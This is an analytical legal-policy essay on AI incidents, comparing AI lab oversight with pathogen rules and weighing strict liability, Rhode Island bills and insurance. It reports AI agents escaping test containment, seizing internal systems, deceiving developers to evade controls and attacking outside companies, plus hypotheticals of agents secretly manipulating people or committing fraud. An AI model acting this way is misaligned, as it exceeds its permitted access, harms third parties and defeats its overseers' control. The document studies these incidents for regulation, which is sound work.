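Research review has already had to deal with AI systems used on members of the public without telling them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether a language model could change people's minds on Change My View, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 of them, some posing as invented people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model was used to infer the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, to make the argument more persuasive.

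The researchers said they had read every comment before it appeared. Their system was therefore less independent than the agents that broke into companies, but they could not claim that its behaviour had surprised them. New Scientist reported that they told the model the forum's members had given informed consent, although nobody had asked the members. Anthropic's false statement that its models had no internet access was, by contrast, a mistake.

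A faculty ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling the forum's members or following its rule on AI. The committee could not stop them, because its advice was not binding. Swiss law requires an ethics committee's approval for research on disease and on the human body, but not for a social science study like this one.

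The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first told the forum's moderators that suppressing the results would be out of proportion, but after a public outcry the researchers agreed not to publish them. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The committee promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities before an experiment starts.

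A member who argued with an invented rape survivor would have had trouble winning damages, since being deceived in an online debate rarely causes a loss that courts recognise. Review was therefore members' main protection. It identified the right problems seven months before the first comment, but failed to protect them because nobody had the power to refuse permission for the study.

### How AI testing compares

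The hacking tests of 2026 can be set beside the biological rules on five points.

| | Dangerous pathogens in the United States | AI agents in US laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | From the funding agency for risky experiments, and through registration for listed agents | No general legal requirement |
| Named responsible person | A Responsible Official whom the government has approved | None required |
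| Containment standard | Four biosafety levels, matched to the agent and the work | Each company's own rules |
| Incident reporting | Immediately for a theft or loss, even without injury | Within 15 days under Californian law, but for few kinds of incident |
| Penalty without harm | Loss of funding, fines or prison | Civil fines for breaking transparency rules |

Prior approval would have mattered most on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had seized a shared internal system. A rule like the one for pathogens would have required staff to stop when the danger appeared and wait for someone outside the team to approve a new plan. An outside reviewer might still have missed the flaw through which the agents escaped, but would probably have asked why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning.

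A named official would also help when different people handle related warnings, as happened at OpenAI in May, June and July. If all those people had had to report to one person with the power to stop the tests, that person would have been much better placed to see the pattern. It would also be easier to prove recklessness against a company whose official had received all three reports and let the tests continue.

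Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily committed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against. An auditor can report that a laboratory is unsafe but, unlike a funding agency or the CDC, has no legal power to close it.

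The accord could still affect liability. Breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal, but California's suit against OpenAI shows how a public assurance can become the basis of a deception claim. An auditor's warning would also be strong evidence of what the company knew.

#### Containment

Biosafety levels run from 1, for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for pathogens such as Ebola that researchers must handle in sealed suits or cabinets. AI laboratories could adopt a similar scale, with the strictest level for AI agents that have no filters and strong hacking skills. Unlike a virus, an AI agent can study the laboratory and look for a weak point, and OpenAI's agents found one that nobody at the company knew about. A standard for AI would therefore have to require not only containment but also people or software that watch the agent and can stop it.

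An official standard would make negligence claims easier. In most US states, breaking a safety law without an excuse counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. Hugging Face would then have to prove only that OpenAI broke the rule and that the breach caused a loss the courts recognise, not what a reasonable laboratory would have done. A condition in a grant or a voluntary accord would not normally have this effect, though a court might treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

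#### Incident reporting

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

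The statute defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The statute defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

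SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, the best-known escape of AI agents so far. The agents injured nobody there and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The state could argue that they deceived OpenAI to get round its controls during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke an escape from the laboratory. But it would also have to show that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

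Biologists must report much smaller problems. Laboratories working with altered genetic material at the two highest biosafety levels must already report even a potential exposure immediately, according to a table of current and proposed rules from NIH (2026). The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the agency's biosafety rules to all biohazards and require reports of any incident at those levels. An equivalent rule for AI would have covered the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May, six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

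Collecting reports of near misses would bring in many reports of trivial events, and a regulator would need enough skilled staff to read them. Near misses are still worth collecting because they reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, which should make companies somewhat less afraid to submit them.

### Lists, funding and delay

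Critics have long complained that the biological rules relied on narrow lists. The 2012 policy on dual-use research covered only 15 agents and toxins, so a scientist could do the same risky experiment on an unlisted agent without special review. The 2024 policy covered many more. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that it "vastly expands" what universities must review and places substantial new burdens on them.

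The 2026 policy replaced the list with a test based on possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

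Lists suit criminal law, because people must be able to tell whether they are committing a crime, but they need careful upkeep. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin because the criminal statute still referred to a list that regulators had since moved. Congress fixed the statute the next year. A broader test based on consequences makes more sense for deciding which experiments need review, because a mistake there causes delay rather than loss of liberty.

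SB 53 has the same weakness as a short list, because it applies only to models above its computing threshold. The amount of computing is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous a particular test is. A smaller model with hacking tools, no filters and an open internet connection may be a greater threat to outsiders than a larger one on an isolated machine. A review rule for AI tests would work better if it were based on the model's tools, filters and internet access.

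The second complaint is that grant conditions do not bind people who take no grants. The government accepts this in its 2026 policy, which says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will consider privately funded work. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* makes the same criticism of the rules on buying synthetic DNA and urges Congress to extend them.

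Rules tied to federal funding leave a smaller gap in biology than they seem to, because an institution that takes any federal money for biological research must assess all its biological research, including privately funded projects. Most universities depend on that money. The leading AI companies pay for their own tests, so the threat of losing a grant would have little effect on them. A rule for AI would have to apply to everyone who does the work, as the Select Agent rules and the German licence do.

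Delay is the hardest objection to answer. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the 2026 ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. The long pause in tuberculosis research supports this objection. The policy allows review within 30 days for emergencies and national security, but the ordinary target is 90 days after the reviewers receive the paperwork.

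Waiting three months before every AI test would be worse, because developers run thousands of tests and use them to find dangers before a model reaches the public. A regulator could avoid most of that delay by approving a laboratory once, along with its isolation, monitoring and responsible official, much as the CDC registers a laboratory for years at a time. The laboratory would need a new approval only if it wanted to remove a safeguard or had just had an escape. Under such a rule, most of OpenAI's tests in 2026 could have gone ahead without waiting, but the restart on 7 July would have needed a new approval first.

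## Liability without fault, and whether it should cover AI agents

A laboratory could register its tests, isolate its machines and monitor its agents, and still lose control of one through a flaw that nobody could have found. Because the laboratory had been careful, it would owe nothing in negligence, and the stranger whose systems the agent damaged would bear the loss. Strict liability would make the laboratory pay even though it was not at fault. Several legal systems already impose strict liability on a few dangerous activities, including some kinds of research, and some scholars want to extend it to powerful AI.

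### Explosives, altered organisms and nuclear reactors

US courts make people pay for harm from "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, even if they were careful. Under Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, reproduced in a class handout from Lewis & Clark Law School, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Driving kills far more people than blasting, but almost everyone drives, so an injured pedestrian generally has to prove that the driver was careless.

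A florist's shopping agent would fail the first condition, and would fail the second too as agents become common. Running an agent with strong hacking skills and no filters comes closer, because only a few organisations do it. But Anthropic accepts that isolating its test machines would have prevented its incidents, and courts tend to apply negligence law instead of strict liability when reasonable care would remove the danger. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable for shipping a toxic, flammable liquid through the Chicago area, because care could have prevented the leak. "Physical harm" means injury to people or damage to land and physical objects, so Hugging Face's copied data and clean-up costs would probably not count.

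Germany's Genetic Engineering Act is a closer model because it covers research. The operator of a laboratory must pay if the properties that genetic engineering gave an organism kill or injure someone or damage property, and a university is as liable as a company. The operator's total liability is capped at €85 million, and victims receive proportionately less if their claims exceed that. The cap does not apply to negligence claims under ordinary German law. Once a victim shows that an altered organism caused the harm, the court presumes that its engineered properties were responsible, unless the operator shows that the organism's other properties probably were. A similar rule for AI would spare victims from explaining what in a model's training led an agent to break into their systems.

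The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 pools the cost of nuclear accidents. Each large power reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation. The insurance covers whoever is responsible, including suppliers, so victims do not have to work out which company to sue.

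Under the Price-Anderson Act, liability is strict only for accidents that the government classes as extraordinary, where nuclear companies give up the defence that they were careful. The government did not class the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as extraordinary, but insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Act treats universities differently from power companies. For a non-profit university's teaching reactor, the federal government covers liability above $250,000, up to $500 million. Taxpayers carry most of that risk because the public benefits from the work.

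A liability pool for AI modeled on the nuclear industry's would be much smaller than the original unless each member paid far more. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each contributed $158 million, they would raise less than $1 billion.

### The risk that remains after reasonable care

The economic case for strict liability rests on the fact that courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether an activity was worth its risks at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was necessary or a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether they used standard safety methods rather than whether they should have built the system.

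Suppose a laboratory could spend $20,000 to cut the expected harm from a test from $100,000 to $10,000. The test is worth $25,000 to the laboratory and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence law, the laboratory pays for the precaution, gains $5,000 and ignores the remaining $10,000 of expected harm, which falls on strangers. The test therefore costs society $30,000 and produces only $25,000. Under strict liability, the laboratory would lose $5,000 on average, so it would cancel the test or find a safer way to run it.

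### Weil's proposal

Weil favours strict liability for developing the most advanced AI systems, treating it like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours strict liability, on the ground that AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do.

Weil argues that strict liability alone would not be enough, because the worst accidents could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. A developer that would go bankrupt after killing a million people has no additional financial reason to avoid killing two million. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for that harm, plus punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

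He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and struggles to find volunteers. Without telling its supervisors, it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay for the risk that a similar system, better at hiding its conduct, would have waited for a chance to do much greater damage.

The size of the extra payment depends on how many near misses happen for every catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost *L* and there are *N* near misses for each one, the developer has to pay about

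$$\frac{L}{N}$$

per near miss. For a loss of $1 trillion and 1,000 near misses, that is $1 billion each, which a large company could pay. With only ten near misses, it is $100 billion each, which hardly any company could. Weil accepts that his scheme fails if near misses are rare, and says governments might then need to approve systems before release.

Companies could also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil replies, in a discussion below his *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024), that punitive damages should depend heavily on whether precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. The principle is sensible, but a jury would find it very hard to apply. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, jurors would have to estimate how often agents that cheat on tests go on to cause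 disasters, and there is no reliable way to do that.

Existing law is a further obstacle. Weil notes that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and he thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change that. But a legislature cannot change the constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. A $1 billion award for a near miss that did $1 million of damage would be 1,000 times the damage. Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld a $10 million award over a fraudulent scheme that had cost the victim only $19,000, partly because the scheme could have cost much more. But the defendant in *TXO* had acted in bad faith, whereas Weil's proposal would also apply to careful developers.

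### The case against

University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that under current law courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. The current *Restatement* dropped an activity's value to the community from its test for strict liability, but many states still use the older version, which considers it.

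The requirement that an activity be uncommon also becomes harder to meet as more companies build powerful models. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell calls it a serious policy mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity. He is right that a danger does not shrink because many people create it, but judges who follow the *Restatement* must still apply the requirement.

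Another difficulty, Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A developer that releases a model is more like a seller, while a laboratory that runs its own hacking agents is a user. The doctrine therefore fits the tests of 2026 better than it fits the case of the assistant that cancelled a gym booking.

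His main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their work does, although much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example publishes its results, which are worth $50,000 to other laboratories. The test now produces $75,000 of value at a cost of $30,000, so it should go ahead. But the laboratory still receives only $25,000, so strict liability would lead it to cancel. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, has a similar concern about AI tools for drug research, which may mainly benefit future patients while today's patients suffer from the errors.

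Shavell and Weil would solve this with subsidies. A grant of a little over $5,000 would make the laboratory run the test, and the laboratory would still have to pay for any accident. Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature could design subsidies precise enough for all the things a general-purpose model does. For instance, a developer that feared paying for every overdose might make its chatbot refuse to discuss safe doses of common medicines, and a general subsidy would not change that. His argument is convincing for products that answer millions of different questions, but weaker for safety research, because a government can identify a laboratory that publishes its tests and pay it for doing so.

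Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. That problem is worse under negligence law than under strict liability, which lets a victim win compensation without proving what the developer knew. The punitive damages Weil proposes would bring the problem back, since the best evidence that an accident could have been catastrophic would often come from the developer's own research.

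*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls strict liability for all AI harms a "siren song". Ramakrishnan would make a smaller change, adapting a rule that courts have used since *Byrne v Boadle* (1863). In that case, a barrel of flour fell from a shop's upper window onto a passer-by, who won without having to show how it fell, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Under Ramakrishnan's version, if a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a human, the jury could infer that its developer had been negligent. He would also let victims recover financial losses in such cases, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a claim by Hugging Face. A developer that persuaded the jury it had been careful would still pay nothing, which would protect useful work but leave innocent victims to bear their losses.

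### Rhode Island's bills

Weil helped design a narrower rule for Rhode Island. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), Weil describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities with fraudulent emails and hides this so well that even a careful user would not notice. The victims cannot blame the user and may be unable to prove that the developer was careless.

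The latest version is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). It would make a developer liable, no matter how careful the developer had been, if its AI system did something that would be negligent, a deliberate wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. The rule would apply only if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. The bill excludes defamation, so it would not have helped the software maintainer whom an agent attacked online. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026), the bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in February 2026, and a Senate committee had held an earlier version, SB 358, for further study in March 2025.

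A less strict House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), would let a developer escape strict liability by showing that its model had met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. That defense might cover an understandable mistake by the model but would not cover identity theft.

Under H 8052, the developer would pay in the case of Alice, whose assistant hacked a cloud company to book a class, because she had been careful. But if she had carelessly switched off the approval step, the developer would no longer be strictly liable, and the cloud company would have to recover from Alice or prove that the developer was negligent. The victim of a careless user with no money could therefore be worse off than the victim of a careful one. Developers would also have a strong reason to accuse their customers of carelessness.

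### Dividing liability by role

Other scholars would divide liability according to what each person chose and controlled. Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from people who encounter it without choosing to, such as a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. The first group could recover from the developer, but would recover less if they had used the agent carelessly. The second group could claim against both the developer and whoever deployed the agent. Herbosch would hold developers strictly liable, with insurance or subsidies to account for the benefits to others. The more a developer had told the deployer about the agent's limits, the greater the deployer's duty of care would be, which would give developers a reason to inform their customers.

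*Acting with AI* focuses on the step that caused the harm. In one of its examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. He had chosen the goal and the agent had chosen the means, as an independent contractor would, so the paper would place liability first on the companies that let the agent make large commitments without asking. The user would share the blame if he had knowingly given it unlimited authority. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, the paper would release the user and hold the developer strictly liable.

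One weakness of the comparison is that a victim can sue a human contractor who does something wrong, but an AI agent has no money to pay damages. *Acting with AI* therefore makes the developer liable instead. That may be good policy, but it does not follow from the law on contractors.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, focus more on evidence. They would treat an agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight and its safeguards as a stand-in for care. A court would then map how the user, the companies and the software interacted, and trace responsibility back to people. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents to copy huge amounts of protected material. The map could show who had let the agent create them without supervision. However, an agent's determination can come from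 its training rather than from its user's wishes. Mythos 5 continued its attack after learning that its target was real, which is weak evidence of what its testers wanted.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that courts should judge AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, rather than by what the system intended, and should hold the people who design, deploy and use it to those standards. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, similarly argue that many supposed obstacles to AI liability disappear when liability does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin's proposal would make the biggest difference in defamation of public figures, because they see no reason to protect software with the actual malice rule, which is meant for human speakers. A deployer could then no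 longer escape liability by not reading what an agent published.

Suppose a careless florist leaves an agent running all night with no spending limit or approval step, and it breaks into a wholesaler's computers to get a lower price. Suppose another florist maliciously orders the same break-in. None of the proposals uses this example, but each suggests how to treat the two cases.

| Proposal | Careless florist | Malicious florist |
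|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island's 2026 bill | The florist pays, and the developer is not strictly liable | Same result |
| Herbosch | The wholesaler can claim against both, and the florist's share depends on what the developer had disclosed | The wholesaler can still claim against both, but the florist should bear nearly all of the loss |
| *Acting with AI* | The companies that let the agent act without asking are liable, and the florist shares the blame for removing the limits | The florist, who chose the means as well as the goal |
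| Mukherjee and Chang | Whoever weakened or left out the safeguards | The florist, whose order the agent's behaviour confirms |
| Ayres and Balkin | The florist and the developer, if either failed to reduce the risk reasonably | The florist, and the developer if its safeguards were unreasonable |

The proposals agree that the malicious florist should pay for the harm, and differ mainly over how much of the damages the developer should pay when the florist was careless. In either case, the wholesaler can collect from the florist only what the florist can afford.

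### A goal-setter who cannot pay

Liability does little to discourage someone who has little to lose, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The precaution that costs $20,000 lowers the chance of a $100 million loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and so saves $90,000 in expected harm. Now suppose that the person running the test owns only $1 million. An accident would cost them everything, but no more than that, so the precaution saves them

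$$\left(\frac{1}{1{,}000} - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right) \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$900.$$

They would spend $20,000 to save $900. On these figures, the precaution saves more than it costs only for someone who owns more than about $22 million.

Strict liability can make the problem slightly worse, as Ramakrishnan suggests. Under negligence, a person who takes the precaution owes nothing even if an accident happens, so taking it saves them the full $1,000 they could otherwise expect to lose. The difference between the two rules is larger for a precaution that only halves the risk, which would save the same person $500 under strict liability and $1,000 under negligence, both far below $20,000.

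A rich company could limit its liability by moving its most dangerous tests into a subsidiary with few assets. Punitive damages would not help, since a defendant who cannot pay $100 million cannot pay $1 billion either. A malicious user with no money has even less to fear from a civil claim, so only criminal law is likely to deter them.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance brings in somebody who can pay. An insurer that covers the whole $100 million gains $90,000 from the precaution. It can make the precaution a condition of the policy, or offer a discount of more than $20,000 to laboratories that take it. Either approach gives the person with $1 million a reason to isolate the test machine.

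This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. Otherwise insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. *Acting with AI* suggests that insurers could charge less for agents that ask before risky steps and keep reliable records. Weil wants the required cover to increase with how dangerous a system's abilities are, and he was still presenting this proposal at Harvard (2026) in February. Under his plan, a company could not train or release a system without this insurance, which would give insurers a power much like a licensing authority's.

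Many insurers have instead been reducing their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general business liability cover. The broadest clause excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI, while a narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation. A florist whose insurer adds the broad clause may have no cover if an agent's mistake injures someone, and may not find out until making a claim.

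Insurers have reason to be cautious, because they have few past claims from which to calculate a price and because one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of accidents on the same day. House fires are much easier to insure because large numbers of them rarely happen at once. Some companies sell separate AI cover, and *Acting with AI* cites a policy for small businesses that HSB, part of the insurance group Munich Re, announced in March 2026. A separate policy puts a price on the risk, but careless businesses are the least likely to buy one unless the law requires it.

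Insurance has other gaps. California forbids insurers to cover wilful wrongdoing, so a malicious user's policy would not pay the victim. It also forbids them to cover punitive damages, so the developer alone would have to pay Weil's near-miss awards there, and its insurer would have no reason to prevent them.

British motor insurance shows how a fund could fill some of these gaps. Insurers pay for the Motor Insurers' Bureau out of drivers' premiums, and it compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, including people they hit on purpose. A levy on AI companies could likewise fund compensation for the victims of agents whose owners are criminal, penniless or anonymous. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same amount, so it would compensate people without making agents safer.

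### Making the developer pay

The developer is the other obvious party with money. If a large developer owed the whole $100 million when its customer could not pay, it would gain the full $90,000 from the precaution. It could also build the safeguard into its software once, for all its customers. If 100 small laboratories ran the same test, the safeguard would reduce expected harm by $9 million, whereas adding it separately would require the laboratories to spend $2 million in total.

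One way to achieve this does not require strict liability. One of several options in the *Restatement* is a rule under which the parties who can pay divide an insolvent party's share in proportion to their own fault. In the earlier example, the bankrupt florist left the wholesaler $150,000 short. The firm that built the agent (30 per cent to blame) and the model's developer (20 per cent) would split that sum three to two, so the builder would pay $180,000 in all and the developer $120,000. The wholesaler would recover everything, but only because both companies had been at fault.

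Strict liability would also apply to developers who did nothing wrong, which is much harder to justify when the user is to blame. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals from a cryptocurrency wallet. Holding the developer liable would be like holding a school liable for burglaries its graduates commit. He also describes a university that carelessly adapts a model for diagnosing rare diseases. The developer could not have supervised that work, and might stop supplying universities if it were liable for all the harm they caused.

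The argument for holding the developer liable is stronger when the agent chose the harmful step and the developer could have blocked it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit what an agent does, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also raise its prices to cover the damage, though careful customers would pay partly for careless ones. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can do little of this afterwards. Strict liability would still make it think harder before publishing, but the precaution would still be worth only $900 to the person with $1 million who runs the model at home.
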